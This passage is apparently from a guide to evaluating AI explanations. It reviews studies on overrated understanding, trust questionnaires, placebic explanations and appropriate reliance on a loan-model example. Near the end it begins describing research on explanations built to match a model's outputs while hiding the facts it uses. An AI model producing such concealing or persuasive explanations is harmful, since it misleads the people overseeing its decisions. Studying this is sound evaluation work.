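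They tested that on only eight volunteers, who rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and partly incorrect. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant (p < .08). The published test statistic, F = .455, doesn't match that p-value, though 4.55 would, so the decimal point may be misplaced. The 42.75 average also exceeds the 40 points that eight five-point statements allow, so the volunteers presumably used a different version of the scale.

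Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) later found 0.746, which is adequate. But consistent answers don't show that the scale is valid. If A liked the false letter, A would probably agree with most of the eight statements, and the answers would be consistent.

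### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrated their understanding long before anyone asked them about AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that one understands how something works in more depth than one does. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
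2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. They overestimated themselves more on causal mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate in judging those other kinds of knowledge. The illusion is therefore more specific than general overconfidence, and we would expect it when people judge how well they understand a model's behaviour, which also involves causal mechanisms.

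Chromik and colleagues summarise four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. First, people overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. Second, they mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work. Third, a complete explanation has no obvious end point, so it is harder to tell whether you know one than whether you know the capital of France. Fourth, most people have little practice in explaining complex things, so they seldom find out that they can't. A chart of A's refusal with bars labelled income, debt and years in the job could easily produce the second mistake, because a reader can name all the parts without knowing that the points for years in the job run out.

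People may also confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The first statement on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale has the same ambiguity. A loan officer may agree with it because they know which button to press. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get.

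Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. Someone who lowers their rating after trying to explain the loan model may therefore have noticed a particular gap in their knowledge of it, or may have become less confident in their understanding generally.

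### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to a loan model. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it used seven features to predict how likely each borrower was to default. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests. Cells were red for features that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it, and Shapley values determined the strength of the colour. Participants could also load more requests, or invent one and see how the prediction changed.

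A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it alone online. The table shows participants' average rating of their own understanding, out of seven, at each stage.

| Stage | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
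| After taking a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings significantly. At the end, however, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave lower ratings than they had after exploring the explanations.

Ratings in the moderated group fell when people had to write down how the model worked, and again when they saw their test results. In the online group, the writing made no significant difference, and ratings fell only when people saw their results. Taking the test without learning the score didn't significantly lower ratings in either group. The online participants had spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, against 9.8 in the moderated group, and had also written more quickly. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence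 only in people who put in the effort.

People did poorly on the test. In six of the eight questions, they chose the range in which the predicted risk would fall, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. These scores are 16% and 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

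Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help to explain the low scores. They understood the colours for individual borrowers but couldn't tell how far to generalise. Some made up rules of thumb from a few features, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk", and missed that gender also mattered. Xuan and colleagues cite the study for this local-to-global mistake.

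It is less clear how inflated the first ratings were. On the study's scale, a 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and someone could know that and still choose the wrong range of risk. Disappointment may also have lowered the final ratings, since the online group's final average was below the one they gave before seeing any explanation. No comparison group took the test and saw its results without first seeing explanations. The study is better evidence that people's ratings change easily than of how inflated they were.

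### When scores and ratings rise separately

Cheng and colleagues tested 199 people on an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The control group saw only a list of the attributes that the algorithm considered. Each of the other four groups used a different explanation. Two explanations were interactive, so people could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision. The other two were static and showed a fixed set of applicants. One interactive and one static explanation included a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the other two hid these workings.

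Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm's behaviour. In three of these, the researchers hid the name of an attribute and asked what increasing it would do, so that people couldn't rely on a belief such as "higher grades must help".

| Explanation | Correct answers (of 12) | Own rating (of 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 |
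| Static, workings shown | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 |

Both interactive explanations raised scores and ratings significantly above the control group's, though people spent more than twice as long on these explanations. Showing the workings raised scores but not ratings. Cheng and colleagues write that all four explanations improved scores, but by their own figures the improvement from the static version with hidden workings was not significant.

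The study estimates that showing the workings led to about one extra correct answer. The regression figures suggest that this estimate partly treats the control group as if it had received a static explanation with hidden workings. Comparing the explanation groups directly gives smaller gains, of 0.79 answers with static explanations and 0.56 with interactive ones. The corresponding gains in people's ratings were only 0.02 and 0.05 points. Showing the workings probably helped, but by less than the study's estimate.

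Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart revealed how complicated the algorithm was, so people felt less sure of what they had learned. The 2018 survey of evaluation methods mentions an experiment that fits this idea, in which more complex explanations left people less satisfied. An evaluator who relied on ratings would have seen no reason to show people how the algorithm worked.

Ratings of understanding also rose with how technically literate people said they were, but scores didn't. People with a bachelor's degree did score higher, without rating their understanding any higher.

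Trust was about the same in all five groups. Some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision, and understanding the algorithm better gave them no reason to change their minds.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If ratings measured what people learn from an explanation, people should rate an empty explanation low. Researchers call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the requester gave no reason, 94% if the requester said they were in a rush, and 93% if the requester said they had to make copies.

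Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried this with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third got explanations of how the app calculated calories and nutritional values.

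People rated on a five-point scale whether they had understood how the app processed the data. The median was 3 without explanations and 4 with either kind. Trust ratings were also higher with both kinds. The app recommended a salad for lunch although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results but didn't test them statistically. The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations didn't describe an actual algorithm, and people's understanding couldn't be tested. Their most useful advice is to compare a new explanation with a placebic one as well as with none, since otherwise an improvement may come merely from people being given a reason.

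In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen followed this advice and added a test. People practised chess puzzles with help from an AI. One group received placebic explanations, such as that a move was the most advantageous, and another received "actionable" ones, such as that it attacked the king and rook at once. The actionable group did better on later puzzles (p = .024), but the groups' satisfaction with the AI did not differ significantly (p = .851). However, the groups were small, and the analysis left out over 40% of the test attempts because they were incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

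In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a larger second study, the same researchers asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security retirement benefits in a series of invented cases. For one case, a placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person would live long, so waiting would pay off in higher monthly payments. After ten practice cases, everyone did ten more without help.

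| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025). Its errors weren't significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = .073), though it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. Satisfaction with the AI was equivalent in the two explanation groups, meaning that the researchers could rule out a difference of half a point or more on a seven-point scale, though only barely (p = .048).

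People often have that result in mind when they say that empty explanations satisfy users as well as informative ones. But two of the three statements it was based on were about enjoying the AI or working with it. Three other statements were closer to perceived understanding, including one about whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases better. On these, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference between the groups (p = .091) nor equivalence (p = .416). People may have noticed some of what the placebic explanations lacked.

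Not every explanation pleases people, either. In both studies, people who got placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation seems to work best when it sounds sensible, as the letter to A does.

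### A system that couldn't see colour

People can also form a false idea of what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in a sentence. For half the items, they secretly gave the systems a greyscale version of the picture. They chose only items that the systems had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale.

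The 160 participants always saw the picture in colour. Half saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. They rated on a five-point scale how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to expose the problem with colour.

Explanations significantly raised every rating for the greyscale items, even though all the answers were wrong. Depending on the system and the set of pictures, average ratings for recognising colours were between 1.69 and 1.84 without explanations and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them. One system, shown a summer landscape in greyscale, answered that it was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", though it couldn't have seen any green. Sieker and colleagues think that such systems guess likely colours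 from the question or the context, so the explanations hid the fact that the systems couldn't see colour.

The higher ratings for colour were clearly a mistake, but they stayed well below the middle of the scale, so most people still recognised that something was wrong. The higher ratings for shapes may have been fair, because a picture still contains its shapes after the colour is removed.

### What ratings are good for

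People's satisfaction with an explanation still matters in its own right. Loan officers who find explanations tiresome may stop reading them, even if they could have learned a lot from them. Some people want only reassurance, like the patient Shymanski and colleagues describe in the chess study, who wants to know that a prescribed drug treats their illness but doesn't care about the chemistry. Low ratings can also alert a developer to confusing wording or missing detail, although Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the cause may sometimes be a complicated model.

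Ratings can also reflect understanding to some extent. In the Social Security study, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −.39) and gave the explanations more credit for helping them (r = −.32). Satisfaction with the AI itself was unrelated to error. Shymanski and colleagues see this as a weakness, because ratings depended more on how well people had done than on which explanation they had received. An evaluator who wants to measure understanding could find it mildly encouraging.

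However, these participants had an advantage because they gave their ratings after the test, having seen their error after every case. Even so, a correlation of −.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in errors. Baer and colleagues, whose participants got no feedback during the test, found correlations of at most .24 between ratings and accuracy. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ratings from experts in the task may be more informative, but nearly all of their own participants were novices.

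### Making ratings more informative

An evaluator can ask people to estimate their test score in advance, for example with "How many of the next 20 decisions will you predict correctly?", and then subtract their actual score from the estimate. A rating out of seven for "I understand the model" doesn't allow this, because it has no correct answer and uses a different scale from the test.

Suppose the bank tests two explanations of its loan model on two groups of people. One group reads the false letter about credit history, and the other reads the true rule about years in the job. Everyone says how satisfied they are and how many of the model's decisions they expect to predict correctly. They then take a test with ten approvals and ten refusals, see the model's answer to each case, and estimate how well they would do on 20 new cases. The numbers here are invented.

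| Average result | False letter | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (of 5) | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Expected score before the test (of 20) | 16 | 14 |
| Actual score (of 20) | 11 | 14 |
| Gap between expected and actual score | +5 | 0 |
| Expected score on new cases, after feedback (of 20) | 12 | 15 |

Readers of the letter were more satisfied and expected higher scores than readers of the rule. But guessing would give ten correct answers, so the letter's readers achieved only 10% of the possible gain over guessing, compared with 40% for the rule's readers. The five-case gap between their expected and actual scores shows that the letter also made them overconfident. This could matter more than the low score if loan officers who think they understand the model stop checking its decisions.

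An average gap of zero can be misleading too. Suppose half the people who read the rule expected to get 18 cases right, the other half expected 10, and all of them got 14. The average gap is zero, but everyone misjudged their own score by four cases. The evaluator should therefore also report the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign.

The expectation after feedback is likely to be more realistic, but it no longer measures the effect of the explanation alone, because people also learn about the model from seeing the correct answers. The bank should keep both figures and put a third group through the same steps with no explanation, to measure how much the test and feedback alone change people's expectations.

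In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. A bank could include it in the training of loan officers, who would then discover what they had misunderstood before they decided real applications.

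## Measuring trust, and telling it apart from appropriate reliance

Loan officers who overestimate how well they understand a model may also follow its advice too readily. Evaluators often miss this overreliance because they ask people how much they trust the system and count higher trust as a success. But higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, and people don't always act on the trust they report.

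### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Stated trust and reliance describe people, whereas trustworthiness describes the system. In 2004 the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. A loan officer trusts a model if they expect it to help them pick borrowers who will repay, and the model is trustworthy if its recommendations are actually good.

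People can rely on something without trusting it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A customer can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Self-confidence and perceived risk affect reliance too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes that people may accept an AI's advice despite reservations about the system.

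Lee and See argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. If the loan model is right about 60% of applicants but officers believe it is right about 90%, an explanation that lowers their trust is an improvement. If the model is right about 90% and officers believe it is right about 60%, the explanation should raise their trust. A one-point rise in trust on a questionnaire could therefore be a success or a failure, depending on how accurate the model is and how much officers already trusted it.

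Calibrated trust isn't enough for an officer to decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern that people could recognise, from systematic ones. If the model is right 80% of the time and the officer 70%, the officer should always follow the model when its errors are random. But if most of its errors concern people who have just changed jobs, the officer could be right more often than the model by overruling it in some of those cases. Even an accurate overall level of trust doesn't show whether the officer overrules the model in the right cases.

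### What trust questionnaires ask

Schemmer and colleagues measured trust with a typical short questionnaire. On a seven-point scale, people rated four statements: that they could trust the AI, that its help was reliable, that it had their interests at heart, and that it was trustworthy.

The answers were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, but as with the satisfaction scale, consistent answers may still be wrong about the system. The researchers adapted the statements from earlier research, much of it on buyers and sellers. The statement about people's interests suits a salesperson better than a program that classifies text. It is also ambiguous for a loan model, because the bank's interests may differ from A's.

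Researchers don't agree on one questionnaire for measuring trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Five used a measure of trust in automation, four measured perceived trust and eight asked about people's confidence in their decisions. Confidence in a decision is different from trust in the model, since an officer may be very confident because they ignored the model.

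Trust questions may also be about the wrong thing. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, found that 15 of 21 comparative studies measured whether people thought the model trustworthy. Only three of the 17 studies that included explanations measured whether people thought the explanation trustworthy. If ratings of the model fall, a developer can't tell from those ratings alone whether people distrust the model or only the explanation they were given.

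The most serious weakness of a trust rating, such as 5.5 out of seven, is that it can't be compared with the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether trust is calibrated. An evaluator can instead ask officers how many of the model's next 20 recommendations will be right. If they say 18 and the model gets 14 right, they overestimate it by four. Nourani and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that participants underestimated an image classifier. Such estimates still cover only the model's average performance, not the cases in which it fails.

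Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often (r = .425, explaining about 18% of the variation). Their stated willingness correlated more weakly with how often they used the AI's explanations (r = .26), and people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less willingness to rely on the AI. An evaluator who wanted high trust ratings would therefore have a reason to discourage people from looking at the evidence.

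### The weak link between explainability and trust

The correlation between explainability and trust appears to be small, although developers often assume that explaining a system makes people trust it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the cut-offs they give in the paper. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

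The average also combines very different results. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The studies covered different systems and explanations, and they measured trust in different ways, with 60 using questionnaires and 30 using methods such as interviews and observation. So a developer can't expect a particular explanation to have the average effect. For example, Cheng and colleagues found no difference in trust between their explanation groups.

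People's trust in a system may come from something other than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where people used a tool to calculate their carbon footprint. They trusted it largely because they believed it was built by researchers rather than a company seeking profit. They appreciated the detailed explanations of how it worked, but these had little effect on their experience or their intention to use it.

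Even a strong correlation would not show whether people's trust was warranted, because the pooled figure takes no account of whether each system deserved it. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and advise designers to work on the system's trustworthiness, which designers can control, rather than try to manipulate how people feel about it. They also quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who point out that an interpretable model may create distrust, because it lets users judge whether to trust it.

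### Two rates for appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, an evaluator needs to know what people would have decided without the advice. Suppose an officer wants to approve an applicant, the model recommends approval, and the officer approves. The officer may have ignored the model. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, and calculate two rates from the rest.

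**Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right:

switches to the AI's answer ÷ all such cases

**Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong:

refusals to switch ÷ all such cases

Both rates run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI gets 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

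Suppose the bank tests its officers on old loans, where it knows who repaid. In 40 cases the model was right and the officer was wrong, and in 20 the reverse was true. The bank then repeats the test with comparable officers who are shown explanations, and gets the same number of each kind of case. The results are invented.

| Result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to good advice | 20 of 40 (0.50) | 30 of 40 (0.75) |
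| Refused bad advice | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 8 of 20 (0.40) |
| Followed any advice | 26 of 60 (0.43) | 42 of 60 (0.70) |
| Final decision correct | 34 of 60 (0.57) | 38 of 60 (0.63) |

The explanation raised the number of correct decisions from 34 to 38, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would adopt it. But it didn't help the officers tell good advice from bad. They became 25 percentage points more likely to follow good advice, while their resistance to bad advice fell by 30 points, from 0.70 to 0.40. Correct decisions increased because the officers followed the model more often, and the model was right in twice as many of these cases as they were.

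If the numbers of cases were reversed, to 20 of good advice and 40 of bad, the same rates would reduce correct decisions from 10 + 28 = 38 to 15 + 16 = 31. The relative cost of the errors matters too. In the original example, the explanation corrects ten mistakes and causes six new ones, so the bank loses money if a new mistake costs more than 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times what it saves by correcting an old one.

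An officer who accepted all the advice would have got 40 of the 60 cases right, more than either group did. Schemmer and colleagues express this as a condition. Provided that decisions stay the same wherever person and AI agree, the two together beat the AI alone only if

relative self-reliance × cases of bad advice > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases of good advice

With the explanation, the officers correctly rejected bad advice in 8 decisions and wrongly rejected good advice in 10, so the condition fails. Without the explanation, the figures were 14 and 20. The explanation narrowed the gap from 6 decisions to 2, but mostly by getting the officers to follow the model's advice more often.

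Both rates can be calculated only when the correct answer is known. A bank seldom learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a test on old loans leaves out many of the people who matter most, including A. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Deciding alone first may also change how people treat the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it can reduce over-reliance, but it can also anchor people to their first answer, so that they give the advice too little weight.

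Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this approach. Another ten used an older one, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched, but neither figure shows whether the advice was good. Only two studies tested people with relevant expertise or experience of AI. The rest used novices, so the reliance rates they found may not hold for loan officers.

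### What happens to the two rates in experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The AI was normally right about 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 so that half its advice was wrong.

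| Average result | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who were given explanations accepted more good advice (measured as relative AI reliance), though this rise was only borderline significant (p = .05). They resisted bad advice slightly less (measured as relative self-reliance), but this fall was not significant (p = .54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI. They may be right, but the reported test statistic is also compatible with a fall in relative self-reliance of about ten percentage points, roughly as large as the rise in relative AI reliance.

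The two groups' trust ratings were almost the same, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the change. Yet people who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. As in the invented bank, they accepted more of both correct and incorrect advice.

Other experiments have found clearer trade-offs, in both directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more good advice than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But they resisted less bad advice than people without explanations, by 1.0 to 24.6% (95% confidence interval). *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite trade-off in an image classification task with 126 people. Explanations shown beside the AI's confidence scores made people better at resisting bad advice and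 worse at accepting good advice.

A single combined score can hide these differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = .515). According to the paper, the overall gain should not be read as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

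One proposal is to explain only when people trust the AI too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that giving explanations that support the AI's advice when trust is low will make people reject less good advice, without an equal increase in the bad advice they accept. But a person's trust may be low because they have noticed a real mistake, and a persuasive explanation could then talk them out of a justified doubt.

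### Can people and an AI do better together than apart?

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, people with the AI's help got 74.6%, and the AI alone got 87.0%. Anything that made people follow the AI would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood its advice.

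Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. In pilot tests, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions right.

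About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. Some versions also explained the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. People earned a bonus for each correct answer and an extra bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

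People helped by the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, and 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%, which was not significantly different (p = .24). Adding explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews (p = .22) or the logic questions (p = .64) either.

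The similar averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

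People's opinions would have made the AI look more helpful than their accuracy did. On the logic questions, 63% of people said the AI's help was useful when it explained a second answer at low confidence, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .87).

This experiment also shows why explained advice should be compared with advice that comes with a simpler aid, not only with no help. A confidence score is easy to produce and quick to read, and adding one to the AI's advice was enough for people and the AI together to do better than either alone. If Bansal and colleagues had compared explained advice only with no help, they could have credited the explanations with a gain that the advice and the score had already produced.

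### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that these disappointing results don't apply to all explanations. People decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking the AI's answer is hard and a mistake would do little harm, they may sensibly accept the answer without checking it.

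In a simplified form of this idea, a loan officer checks a recommendation if

p × v > c

Here p is the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, v is the value of catching a mistake, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose the officer thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong and would spend 30 minutes to avoid a wrong decision. A check is then worth three minutes. If it takes five, the officer accepts the recommendation without checking. An explanation that points to the right page of the file might cut the time to two minutes, in which case the officer would check.

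But the explanation may also change p. If it convinces the officer that only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a check is worth just a minute and a half, and the officer will skip it again. An explanation can make checking easier and still reduce checking, because it also raises trust.

Vasconcelos tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. A maze suits the argument because checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is usually easier than finding a route.

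Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld make the related argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that explanations rarely do this. An explanation may accurately describe how the AI reached its answer and still give people no way to check whether the answer is correct.

This argument fits the hotel study. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI but not whether the reviewer ever stayed at the hotel, and people working without the AI were barely better than chance at judging that. Explanations did not significantly affect their resistance to bad advice. The argument also fits the exception in Bansal and colleagues' study, where people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews.

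The beer reviews fit less well. Anyone can check whether a review is positive by reading it to the end, yet explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The highlights may have made it easier to stop reading early than to check the whole review. Bansal and colleagues show a review in which a highlighted opening could lead people to overlook a negative ending. In their pilot study, highlighting words for both answers weakened the effect. The logic questions may pose another difficulty, because a two-sentence argument for a wrong answer is quick to read but may be hard to refute.

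These interpretations came after the results, and the tasks differed in many ways besides the effort of checking. The maze experiments are more direct evidence because Vasconcelos deliberately varied the effort required, but few decisions resemble solving a maze. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without explanations. This is compatible with the argument if most of the explanations gave people nothing they could verify, but an average can't show whether that was the case.

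Evaluators can also reduce over-reliance without explaining anything. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" among the methods that have improved reliance. It makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to decide before they see the advice, though it doesn't make the advice easier to check. By contrast, their review lists feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

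An explanation of a loan decision helps an officer catch wrong data more than it helps them catch a bad rule in the model. Suppose A has spent three years in the job, but the file says one. If the explanation mentions the one year, an officer can check it against A's employment contract, correct the score from 32 to 42 and approve the loan. If the data are right but the model's rule is bad, the same explanation helps much less, because no document can show whether A will repay. A bank should include both kinds of mistake in its test and calculate relative self-reliance separately for each. If officers catch the wrong data but not the bad rule, the bank knows it still needs another way to find bad rules.

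## Testing whether an explanation informs or only persuades

An explanation that makes loan officers follow more of a model's advice, good and bad alike, persuades them without informing them. An online shop may want such an explanation, since it earns money whenever a customer accepts a recommendation. Research on recommender systems therefore produced an early way to measure persuasion, and soon afterwards a way to check whether it led people to good choices.

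### Selling a film, then watching it

In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining a recommendation on MovieLens, a film website. Users looked at each display and rated how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film scored highest. Users didn't have to watch the films, so the study measured only how well each display promoted a film, and a display that promoted bad films just as well would have got the same score.

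Bilgic and Mooney added the missing step in 2005 by asking users of a book recommender to rate books before and after trying them. A chart of similar readers' ratings, the kind of display that had done best in the earlier comparison, led people to overrate the books before trying them. Keywords from a book's description helped them judge it more accurately.

Nobody can try out a refused loan, so an evaluator of loan explanations has to know in advance which outputs are right.

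### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit its readers' preferences, knowledge or limits. This can be harmless, as when the bank writes "Each year in your job adds five points" and leaves out the four-year limit to keep the sentence short. But the false letter about credit history also counts as persuasive, so the definition doesn't separate simplification from deception.

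Herman's main worry is that tests on people can favor inaccurate explanations. People find a model easier to trust and understand when it matches what they already expect. If they expect something false, an explanation can score better by fitting that expectation and describing the model less accurately. Researchers then imitate the methods that scored best, which spreads the bias.

One of Herman's remedies is to build explanations in two steps. The developer first makes the most accurate version that the format allows, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then adapts it for readers, perhaps by cutting everything below the tenth level. Comparing the two versions shows how much less accurate the adaptation is.

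But that comparison can miss a serious omission if accuracy only means agreement with the model's outputs. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) produced explanations that agreed with a model almost perfectly but hid which facts it used. They first asked 47 law students who had some knowledge of bail decisions which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender.

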